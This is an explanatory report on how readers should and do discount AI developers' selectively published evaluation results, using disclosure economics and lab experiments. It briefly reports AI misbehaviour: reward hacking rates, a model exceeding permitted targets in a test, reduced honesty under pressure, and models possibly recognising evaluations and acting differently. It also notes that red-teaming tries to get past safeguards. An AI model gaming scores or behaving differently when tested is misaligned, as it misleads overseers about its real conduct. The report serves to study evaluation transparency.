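# How readers discount selectively reported AI evaluation results

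## Reported AI test results and the outsiders who read them

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish some of the results. They use these results to claim that a model does useful work well and that it is safe enough to release. Journalists, researchers, customers and regulators must decide how much to believe, usually knowing that the company chose what to show them. Readers of drug trials and company accounts face the same problem.

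### Evaluations, system cards and safety cases

An evaluation is a test of an AI system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that yields a reportable result. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In a software benchmark, for example, a program may mark the model's answers by running hidden tests on the code the model writes. Other evaluations depend on people. In red-teaming, one of the usual methods according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, testers try to get past a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task.

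Developers publish most of these results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and describes its testing, risks and safeguards. System cards grew out of the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed at Google in 2019 (Chae, Kim and colleagues, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). Some are now as long as a book. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from weapons-related risk to coding. Google divides the material between two documents. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi counted 14 pages in that model's card and 217 in its safety and security report.

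A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In the version that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets out, the argument has to conclude that the system is safe enough, not merely that the developer ran the best available tests. A safety case has to explain why the results suffice, while a card can list them and leave the reader to draw the conclusion.

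The developer normally writes all of these documents and runs most of the tests behind them. Anthropic states that it ran most of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. It also brings in third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test the model or review the developer's tests. One of these is METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

### What an outsider can check

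Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark on it, given enough money and skill. Such checks sometimes support the developer's score. Anthropic reports a score of 52.3% for its earlier model Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks done through a command line, and the public leaderboard lists 51.8%. Outsiders can also run their own tests. The startup Gray Swan pays for its own public assessments and controls the conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying TechCrunch, gives Gray Swan's figures for reward hacking as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting gaps in the scoring without doing the task. A buyer can also try the model on a week's real work.

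Much else is unavailable to outsiders. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and they keep "helpful-only" versions without safeguards to see what the model could do if it never refused. Anthropic's red-teamers generally worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Outsiders cannot repeat that work without an invitation, and they cannot see a run that the company never mentioned. There is also usually no second report to compare with the first. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-and-benchmark pairs in its collection.

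Disclosure laws give regulators some leverage. Chae and colleagues note that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act require developers of models above certain thresholds of training computation to disclose safety risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses the models these laws cover.

### From the test to the headline

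One widely repeated result illustrates the choices involved in reporting test scores. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments.

When a test result is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether nobody ran the test or somebody ran it and withheld the score. The programmer Simon Willison noticed at the launch that Claude Fable 5, Astra's obvious rival, had no published ARC-AGI-3 result. Similarly, the research firm SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for most Chinese models, but The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* points out that the companies could have tested in private. Developers also skip tests for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's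 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company may omit uplift trials for a model that does not push the frontier, because the result would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk.

The version of the model and its settings also matter. Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and keeps track of its work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The figure is 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra reached 96.7% in the adapter even with the reasoning setting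 switched off. Neither figure is wrong, but a customer who will use the model with software similar to the adapter may care more about the adapter's figure, while someone comparing companies needs the standard one.

Developers can also choose which effort setting to report. Anthropic ran most of its capability tests on Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, but for FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, it quotes 63.6% at medium effort, where the model scored highest. It also plots the scores at the other settings, so a careful reader can compare them.

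Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Anthropic's standard practice is to average capability scores over five trials. OpenAI's launch figures for Astra included 99.2% "within four attempts" on a reverse-engineering test, which Willison repeated with the qualifier. The two kinds of score are hard to compare. A model that solves a task half the time on a single try has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of solving it at least once in four independent tries.

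After the runs, the reporter decides which results to publish and on which tasks. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the original program did poorly on the hidden tests. It had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in a physics benchmark. Anthropic gave a sensible reason for each change, but a less scrupulous reporter could use the same step to drop tasks on which its model scored badly. Checking can also be uneven. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, the company re-verified only its best-scoring single-agent configuration.

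Readers can end up with a selected result even when the testers published everything relevant, because summaries and headlines can leave some of it out. ARC Prize put both of Astra's scores in the first line of its summary. The comparison that spread was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the mismatched pair without the caveat. A company can also choose favorable comparisons in its own documents. thezvi complained that Google compared Argon with one older Gemini model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always won.

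### Concealment and selection

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish based on what they show. It takes two forms, and readers may respond to them differently.

Concealment is leaving a result out when there was room to report it. Clear cases are hard for outsiders to document, but third-party evaluators sometimes see results that a company has not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, lists a nonpublic supplement that Anthropic shared with the reviewers. The supplement included some results from the company's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its own research. The public report could have included them. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep them confidential, and the omission alone does not show that the results were bad. It would count as selective reporting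 only if Anthropic left the results out because of what they showed.

Selection means filling a limited report with the most favourable results from a larger pool. The best-known AI example comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site had let a few companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

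Reporting only the highest of many scores inflates the result even if nobody alters a number. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true level. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine, but a reader who sees only that score cannot tell how much.

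### Face value and the discount

The Astra result can also help define the remaining terms. The face value of a result is what it would imply if someone had picked it for the report at random. At face value, the 99.9% implies that Astra completes practically everything in ARC-AGI-3. Suppose a reader sees only that figure, suspects it was the best of several, and estimates that the model would score 80% under standard conditions. Her discount is the gap between what the result implies at face value and what she believes after seeing it, which here is about 20 points.

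She would have needed a discount of 37 points to reach the right answer, since Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. If she had wanted to know how Astra performs with the adapter, any discount would have been a mistake, so whether a discount is right depends on the question the reader is asking. One case isn't enough to judge a discount, because a reader can reason well and still get the answer wrong. Over many reports selected in the same way, the right discount is the average gap between what the results imply at face value and what is true.

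Now suppose she had seen only the 62.7%. That would be moderate evidence, a result that is mildly favourable at face value but weaker than the best the reporter could have hoped to show. The score is well above the older model's, but a suspicious reader may wonder why the company had nothing better to report if it was free to choose.

### Which way is favourable

An organization reporting test results wants a high score on a capability test and a low score on a test of dangerous abilities or bad conduct. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. A reader who discounts that result would estimate Astra's rate to be higher than 0%.

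Which testing choices should worry a reader depends on whether the developer benefits from a high score or a low one. On a coding benchmark, extra attempts and a well-tuned harness make a model look better. On a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, a low score makes the developer look better, and a weak effort to draw out the model's abilities helps produce one. The essay *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for such weak efforts, and said they shared too little for outsiders to tell how much they were underestimating their models. Some results can be read as either good or bad, such as Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skill, which may please a security firm and alarm a regulator.

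Developers do publish results that count against them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that it was less honest under pressure. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Three weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the new model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models it evaluated in agent tests without the extra production safeguards. These disclosures are some evidence of candour, but they cannot rule out that the company left out something worse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that the company's August 2026 report left him moderately reassured "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it."

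### Doubts about the choice and doubts about the test

A reader may also distrust a result because the test was poor or because the model behaved differently under test. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that scores can shift with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's 2026 Risk Report raises the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than researchers can detect, and act accordingly. These doubts about validity would remain even if a developer published every result of every run, which would remove any doubt about selection.

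It is an open question whether readers discount favourable results that were selectively reported. If they do, it is also unclear how much they discount strong and moderate results, and whether the discount is too small or too large. Readers who discount too little will trust a model more than the evidence supports, while those who discount too much will disregard sound evidence and give careful developers less reason to publish any.

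## What a rational reader should infer from a result someone chose to report

To judge whether readers discount selectively reported results too little or too much, we need to know what a perfectly rational reader would conclude. Economists have worked this out for information disclosed by sellers, company managers and medical researchers. Their models describe ideal reasoning, which may differ from how people actually reason.

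### The reporting rule

Yudkowsky (2007) gives an informal version of the reasoning in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. A coin is equally likely to be heads-biased, landing heads two times in three, or tails-biased, landing heads one time in three. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If he had decided in advance to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds that the coin is heads-biased, so the listener should put them at 8 to 1. If his rule was to report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails and the odds are 1 to 16. If he had decided to speak only if he was more than 98% sure that the coin was heads-biased, the listener should be more than 98% sure too.

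The listener therefore has to compare how likely the speaker was to make this announcement if the coin favoured heads with how likely if it favoured tails. The announcement is true in every version, and taken at face value it is always 8-to-1 evidence.

In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky adds that while a hired advocate is still listing good points, each one should raise the listener's confidence, because he might have many more. When he says "therefore", her confidence should drop sharply, because she now knows he has no more to offer.

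Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. A reader who already knows the best evidence for her own side has no reason to infer that more of it is hidden. Suspicion is appropriate for someone who is new to a question and has heard only one side, as is usually true of people reading a system card.

### Why silence should look bad

Concealment is the simpler case. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100. The seller knows the number and may leave it off the label, but he may not lie. If he prints "at least six apples", buyers can infer that the box holds exactly six, because with seven he could have charged more by printing "at least seven", and they can infer by the same logic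 that a box with no label is empty.

For example, suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its developer knows the figure and can prove it for free. If no developer disclosed anything, readers would estimate each model's quality at the average, 0.5. Every developer with a model above 0.5 would then gain by disclosing. Once they did, the remaining models would lie between 0 and 0.5, and readers would estimate them at 0.25. Developers with models between 0.25 and 0.5 would then disclose too, lowering the estimate for the rest to 0.125. This process, called unraveling, would continue until only a developer with a model at 0 had nothing to gain by disclosing.

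*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides by Smith, gives the general proof. If readers' estimate of a silent developer settled above the minimum, every developer better than that estimate would disclose. The remaining silent developers would all be at or below the estimate, and their average would be lower than it, so rational readers would lower the estimate.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman facing a buyer, whose attitude he described as extreme scepticism. A reader in the buyer's position doesn't need to discount anything she is shown. She is suspicious only of what is withheld, and her suspicion leads the other side to withhold almost nothing.

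The result depends on a long list of assumptions:

- Readers know that the reporter has the result.
- They know which results he would like them to see, and he always wants their estimate to be as high as possible.
- They know the range of results he could have had, as Grossman's buyers know the size of the box.
- He cannot lie, because anyone can check the claim afterwards at no cost.
- Disclosure costs him nothing, and he has room to disclose everything.
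- Readers make the inference, and he expects them to.

Grossman also assumed that the seller would never meet the buyer again, to give the seller the strongest reason to mislead. Repeat business should therefore make disclosure more likely. When buyers cannot check quality even after the sale, the seller in his model offers a warranty against breakdown, and buyers draw the same sort of conclusion if it provides less than full coverage.

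### When there may be nothing to hide

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's earnings. According to Smith, Dye's answer was that a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), by Jung and Kwon, concludes that investors cannot tell an uninformed manager from one with bad news, so only part of the information comes out.

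The quality score shows how much comes out. Let *q* be the probability that the developer has run the test, and let *T* be the score below which it keeps quiet. Two groups are silent. Developers that never ran the test make up a share 1 − *q* of the total, and their average quality is 0.5. Developers with a score below *T* make up a share *qT*, and their average is *T*/2. A developer exactly at *T* must be indifferent between speaking and silence, so *T* is also the readers' estimate of a silent developer:

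*T* = [(1 − *q*) × 0.5 + *qT* × *T*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qT*]

The solution is *T* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the probability that the developer has run the test. If *q* is 0.5, readers should expect a score of about 0.41 when the developer reports nothing, and the developer withholds any score below that. The threshold falls to about 0.24 when *q* is 0.9 and to 0.09 when *q* is 0.99. Even at 0.99, a developer with a very poor score can still benefit from withholding it, because readers can't distinguish that developer from the few that never ran the test.

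A missing score on a famous public benchmark should count heavily against a large developer, because the developer has very probably run the test. A missing uplift trial should count for much less, since a developer may have an ordinary reason not to run one. Most Chinese models have no published safety tests, and how much this should count against them depends on how likely it is that their developers tested privately. With *q* at 0.5, silence lowers the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.41. That estimate is too harsh on an honest developer that never tested and too lenient on one that is hiding a terrible result.

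### When disclosure is costly

Publishing a result may help competitors, or the developer may have to pay someone to verify it. Smith sets out the standard model, due to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, in which disclosure has a fixed cost *c*. A reporter discloses only if the gain over staying silent covers that cost, so only those with quality above some threshold *T* disclose. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the silent reporters average *T*/2. A reporter at the threshold does equally well either way, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, reporters with quality below 0.2 stay silent, and readers estimate their quality at 0.1. If the cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses.

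Readers seldom know the reporter's cost of disclosing a result. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) therefore treats it as a random amount that only the reporter observes. The older fixed-cost model is the special case in which the cost is always the same, and Dye's is the special case in which it is either zero or infinite, because an infinite cost has the same effect as having nothing to disclose.

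Suppose that disclosure costs nothing for half of developers and 0.4 for the other half, and that readers cannot tell which is which. In equilibrium, readers estimate an unreported score at about 0.28. Developers with no cost withhold scores below 0.28, and those with the high cost withhold scores below 0.68. The withheld results are therefore a mixture of poor ones and fairly good ones that were too costly to publish. Developers withhold 48% of results overall, compared with 40% if they all faced the average cost of 0.2. This agrees with the paper's finding that uncertainty about costs reduces disclosure when costs are low or quality is very uncertain.

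Bertomeu and colleagues also correct a common claim that any cost of disclosure must lead to some withholding. If disastrous outcomes are common enough, silence looks so bad that everyone can end up disclosing despite the cost. Their model also allows for the disclosure of bad news. Many of the managers' earnings forecasts they fitted it to were negative surprises, which the classical models rule out. A reporter with a low disclosure cost will publish a mediocre or poor result so that readers don't assume a worse one. The unfavourable findings in Anthropic's system cards may partly reflect this, so they don't show by themselves that the company publishes everything.

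All of these models assume that the reporter wants to look as good as possible. That assumption fails when a very good result attracts unwelcome attention. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which an outside party is more likely to take action against the firm after good news. In some of the model's equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate results. An AI developer whose system scores very high on a test of cyberattack skill may be in a similar position, in which case a reader would be wrong to infer a low score from its silence.

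### The best K out of N

Unraveling also requires the reporter to have room to disclose every result. In one version of Milgrom's model, a salesman has N pieces of data and reports only the most favourable. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) builds on this model by letting the reporter show at most K of N results. He can only conceal results when K equals N, but when N is much larger than K he can select which ones to show, and concealment hardly matters.

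In one equilibrium, the reporter shows the K best results, and the reader assumes that no hidden result is better than the worst one shown. Other equilibria exist, including some where the reporter's choice depends on the truth, but this is the only kind in which a better-looking report always leads the reader to a more favorable belief.

Their example uses two urns. A fair coin flip determines which urn the reporter uses. The reporter draws N balls from it, putting each one back, and the reader has to guess which urn they came from. In AI terms, the good urn is a good model, each draw is a test result, and A is the best grade.

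| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Bad urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

Suppose the reporter can show one ball (K = 1). If he drew only one, the chance of an A was 45% from the good urn and 10% from the bad urn. After seeing an A, the reader's belief in the good urn should therefore be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. For a B, the chances are 25% and 20%, so it should be 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.20), or 0.56. These are the face values of the two results, and B is moderate evidence.

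Now suppose that the reporter drew ten and shows the best. The probability that he has at least one A is 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or 99.7%, with the good urn and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, with the bad one. After seeing an A, the reader should put the probability of the good urn at 0.997 / (0.997 + 0.651), or about 0.60. The A is now weaker evidence because a reporter with the bad urn can usually find one too.

If the best of ten balls is a B, none of the ten was an A. That happens about once in 400 attempts with the good urn, but about a third of the time with the bad one. A B drawn by itself mildly favours the good urn, but a B that is the best of ten should lower belief in the good urn from 0.56 to 0.008.

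| Result shown | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 50 | N is 1 or 10, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.008 | almost 0 | 0.33 |

With 50 draws, nearly every reporter has an A to show, so seeing one should barely change the reader's beliefs. With N = 10 draws, the right discount is about 0.2 for an A, which corresponds to a strong AI result, and about 0.55 for a B, which corresponds to a moderate one. A reader who applied the same discount to both would discount the A too much and the B much too little. The students who played this game became more sceptical as N rose, but not sceptical enough.

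The collapse occurs with as few as two draws. If the reporter drew two balls and showed the better one, belief in the good urn should be 0.79 after an A and 0.40 after a B, so one hidden draw is enough to turn the B into evidence against the good urn.

### When the reader does not know N

The last column of the table is closer to real life. In it, the reader thinks the reporter was equally likely to have drawn one ball or ten. The chance of seeing an A is then the average of the two cases, 72% for the good urn and 38% for the bad one, so her belief that the urn is good should be 0.66 after an A and 0.33 after a B.

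She can also use the result to update her estimate of N. An A should make her 75% sure that there were ten draws, since ten draws often produce an A. A B should move her slightly towards a single draw, to 58%. She should therefore discount a B somewhat less when she doesn't know N than when she knows there were ten draws, because the reporter may have been honest and had only one ball to show.

A reported B lowers the reader's belief in the good urn whenever the reader thinks there is more than about a 14% chance that the reporter drew ten. A fairly trusting reader can therefore be right to think less of a model after seeing a mildly favourable result. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes a similar point with arguments drawn from a normal distribution, where an advocate who offers less than the best available case can move a rational listener the other way. Some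 psychological models of persuasive speakers also predict such reversals.

Farina and colleagues assumed in their main model that the players know N, so that wrong guesses about it could not explain the players' mistakes. Their main predictions also held in a simple version where only the reporter knows N.

### When selection helps the reader

A reader who knows how the reporter selects results often has no reason to prefer a random result to a selected one. Farina and colleagues credit Fishman and Hagerty with showing in 1990 that, as N rises, a report can become more informative at first but eventually becomes worthless.

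Selective reporting can make a reader's judgments more or less accurate, depending on how many tries the developer gets. Suppose that good and poor models are equally common, that a good model passes a test 50% of the time and a poor one 10%, and that the developer publishes a pass if it has one. A reader who accepts the model if she sees a pass and rejects it otherwise is right 70% of the time when the developer gets one try. With four tries, a good model produces at least one pass 94% of the time and a poor one 34%, so she is right 80% of the time. The extra tries give good models that failed by chance more opportunities to pass, so the lack of a published pass becomes stronger evidence that a model is poor. With 50 tries, she is right only about half of the time, because almost every poor model passes at least once too.

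The same pattern appears when the reporter can show three balls. Farina and colleagues measure how informative the report is by the correlation between the true urn and the reader's guess. Under rational play, the correlation is 0.70 when the reporter draws three balls and shows them all, 0.85 when he shows the best three of ten, and 0.24 when he shows the best three of fifty. Three As from ten draws are strong evidence because a reporter with the good urn can produce them 90% of the time, and one with the bad urn only 7%. A reader who sees them should believe with probability 0.93 that the urn is the good one, compared with 0.60 after a single A. For any given number of draws (N), showing more balls (K) makes the report more informative.

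*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen 2017; published in *Econometrica* in 2021) studies scores on a continuous scale. The reader sees a score equal to a product's true quality plus random noise, and must accept or reject the product. Under selection, she sees the highest of *k* scores. Whether this helps her depends on the shape of the noise. A reader who knows *k* always gains from selection if the noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, and always loses if it follows an exponential distribution, which has a thicker upper tail. With evenly spread noise, selection helps a reader who mainly fears accepting a bad product and hurts one who mainly fears rejecting a good one.

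With normally distributed noise, the best score among 27 equally good chatbot variants is about 20 points too high on average, but it varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation of about 5 points instead of 10. A reader who knew there were 27 variants could subtract 20 points and get a better estimate than a single random score would give her. If she thought there were only five, she would subtract about 12 and her estimate would still be about 8 points too high on average. Di Tillio and colleagues find more generally that uncertainty about the extent of selection tends to harm the reader.

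They also describe a case in which a naive reader loses nothing by failing to discount. The noise is symmetric, she starts out exactly undecided, and she mistakes the better of two scores for a randomly chosen one. She accepts more bad products and rejects fewer good ones, and the two effects cancel. Her beliefs are still mistaken, but failing to discount does not always lead to worse decisions.

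These results do not justify selective reporting by developers in every case. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2017), by the same three economists, compares ways of manipulating a medical trial whose outcomes are simply good or bad. An evaluator who needs strong evidence before she accepts a treatment is worse off when the researcher runs several experiments and then chooses which to report. Sometimes the researcher is worse off too, because the evaluator stops trusting any result, and both would benefit if he could prove that he had not selected.

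### Hidden testing

So far we have taken N, the number of tests, as given. In practice the reporter chooses N, and readers do not see the choice. Economists call this hidden testing, as in Herresthal's *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2022).

If readers believed every reporter drew a single ball, they would put the probability of a good urn at 0.82 after seeing an A. A reporter with the bad urn could then raise his chance of having an A to report from 10% to 19% by secretly drawing twice. Readers who understand this will stop assuming single draws, which hurts the reporter who did draw only once. If they expect ten draws and he reports an honest B, they will put the probability that his urn is good at 0.008, when 0.56 would be right. He has to draw more balls just to avoid looking worse than he is, a problem reflected in the subtitle of Emeric Henry's 2009 article on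 the disclosure of research results, "The Cost of Proving Your Honesty".

Di Tillio and colleagues analyse a researcher who pays for each extra observation and then chooses the best one to report. For one particular noise distribution, the evaluator expects the extra testing and corrects for it exactly, so it changes neither her decisions nor the researcher's chance of approval, and he loses what he spent on the tests. He would do better if he committed to a single observation or let the evaluator see how many he collected.

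How hard a test is to repeat therefore affects how informative a good result is. If draws took no effort and were unlimited, every reporter could continue until he had an A, and an A would carry no information. He would need 2.2 draws on average with the good urn and 10 with the bad one. When each draw takes a lot of effort, a reporter with the bad urn is more likely to give up, so an A is still somewhat informative. A developer can rerun an automated benchmark with a new prompt fairly easily, but an uplift trial needs recruits and weeks of work. Other things being equal, readers should suspect more hidden attempts behind the benchmark result.

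### N and K in AI reports

For an AI result, N is the number of scores the developer could have published in place of the one it did. N grows with every training snapshot, harness, effort setting, prompt and choice of tasks. K is the number of scores that reach the reader. A headline has room for one, and a launch page may have room for a dozen. A system card of more than 200 pages can fit nearly everything, so the reasoning about silence applies better than the reasoning about urns when a result is missing from it.

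Some reports state N, so readers can calculate the discount. For example, OpenAI reports a figure of 99.2% "within four attempts" for Astra. If the attempts on each task were independent, the model's average success rate on a single attempt must lie between about 70% and 99.2%. It is about 70% if all the tasks are equally hard, and higher if the model solves most of them every time and a few hardly ever. The range is wide, but a reader who wasn't told about the four attempts would not know to calculate a range at all.

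Outsiders usually don't know N and have little to estimate it from. The draws are also unlikely to be independent. Ten snapshots of one model share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so choosing the best of them inflates the score by less than choosing the best of ten unrelated results would. If ten snapshots are equivalent to only two independent draws, the right belief after a B is nearer to 0.40 than to 0.008. A reader who counts every possible setting as a separate draw will discount too much.

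In the models, the reporter can hide a result but cannot invent one. That holds for a public benchmark that outsiders can rerun, but not for a test on an internal snapshot of an AI system, which they have no way to check. The urn calculation leaves out any doubt about whether such a result is accurate.

The models also assume that the reporter wants only to be thought as well of as possible. But AI developers answer to several audiences, and they expect to publish again in a few months. Smith notes that managers often release bad news, and suggests they do so because they fear lawsuits and care about their reputation. A developer with such motives will report less selectively than the reporter with the urns, so readers should discount its moderate results less.

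Finally, the reader in the urn game knows that A is the top grade and how often each urn produces one. With a new AI evaluation, she may not know what a good model would score. If a developer reports 60% on a test it designed itself, she cannot tell whether that is an A or a B, and she should discount the two very differently.

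## Laboratory games: do people allow for hidden and hand-picked evidence?

Economists have tested the theory of disclosure by paying people, mostly students, to play reporters and readers. The reporter earns more when the reader's guess is high, and the reader earns more when her guess is accurate. The reporter can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Because the experimenters know the truth and everything the reporter could have shown, they can work out the right discount and compare it with the one readers applied. None of these experiments used AI results.

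### Silence about a single number

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unraveling in a simple game. A computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it only to the reporter, who could reveal it or say nothing. The reader then guessed the number. In theory, reporters should reveal every number above 1, so readers should take silence to mean a 1.

The 2018 revision of Jin, Luca and Martin's 2015 working paper describes an experiment in which 324 people at a Harvard laboratory played 45 rounds each. Reporters revealed more than 90% of 4s and 5s and about 81% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. They gained by hiding a 2, because readers who saw no number guessed a little over 2 on average.

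The game came in three versions. In the first, players kept the same role throughout and got no feedback. In the second, they switched roles at random and got no feedback. In the third, they switched roles and learned the secret number after every round.

| Version | Average hidden number, all rounds | Average guess after silence, all rounds | Average hidden number, last 15 rounds | Average guess after silence, last 15 rounds |
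|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 1.73 | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| No feedback, random roles | 1.80 | 2.28 | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| Feedback, random roles | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

A reader who drew no conclusion from silence would guess 3, the average of the five numbers. Across all rounds without feedback, readers' guesses averaged about 2.25, when they should have averaged about 1.75. Readers therefore discounted from 3 by roughly 60% of the right amount.

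Jin and colleagues also asked players what they thought the others had done. Readers knew that reporters almost never revealed a 1, but they underestimated how often reporters revealed 2s and 3s. In the version with fixed roles, they guessed that reporters revealed 2s 27% of the time, when the actual rate was 42%. They therefore overestimated the chance that a silent reporter held a 2 or a 3. Reporters predicted the readers' guesses accurately.

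Playing the other role did not correct the mistake. Many players who shrewdly hid low numbers as reporters were too trusting as readers. Higher stakes made little difference either. When a single guess was worth ten times as much, readers fell about 9% short of the best expected payoff, compared with 10.5% in the ordinary rounds, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Repeated feedback made readers' guesses more accurate. Readers who learned that they had guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time they saw nothing, and in the last 15 rounds their average guess was within 0.03 of the truth. General information about reporters was less useful. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed some players how often reporters in their session had revealed each number, which was enough to calculate the average hidden number. Among players who had received no feedback before,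 the average guess after silence was 2.13 in the five rounds before they saw these statistics and 2.17 in the five rounds after, when the hidden numbers averaged 1.6. Telling people how often AI developers leave out a certain kind of result may similarly do little to change how they interpret a particular omission.

### One result shown, another missing

A system card covers many subjects, so a developer that leaves out one result usually reports others. The contrast might make readers more suspicious of the omission. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested this with 120 students at the University of Maryland, who played 50 rounds without feedback. Half played a version of the one-number game. For the other half, the computer drew two independent numbers, and the reporter could reveal both, one or neither.

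The one-number game gave almost the same result as before, with readers guessing 2.25 on average when the reporter stayed silent. When there were two numbers, reporters hid less. They revealed 33% of the 1s and 2s, up from 16.5%, and 65% of all numbers, up from 57%. In 37% of rounds, they revealed one number and hid the other, and in 87% of those rounds the hidden number was no higher than the revealed one.

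Reporters hid less because they expected readers to be suspicious. When Farina and Leccese asked reporters what readers would guess, their average answer was 1.97 when both numbers were hidden and 1.75 for a number hidden beside a revealed one. But readers were less suspicious than in the one-number game. Their average guess for a hidden number rose to 2.58, and it was higher than in the one-number game even when they could see the other number. The disclosure rates imply that the hidden numbers averaged about 1.9, so readers applied a little over a third of the right discount.

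If people read launch pages the same way, they will be no more suspicious of a missing score when the developer has published a dozen good ones. But developers who expect suspicion may publish more anyway, as the reporters in this experiment did.

### The best ball out of fifty

In the games so far, the reporter could only hide what he had. Farina and colleagues also let him choose which evidence to show, using the game with two urns and balls graded A to D. They recruited 414 students at Columbia and New York University and assigned each to one of six versions. The reporter, who knew which urn the balls came from, could show either one ball or three. He had drawn either exactly that many, ten, or fifty, and the reader knew how many he had drawn.

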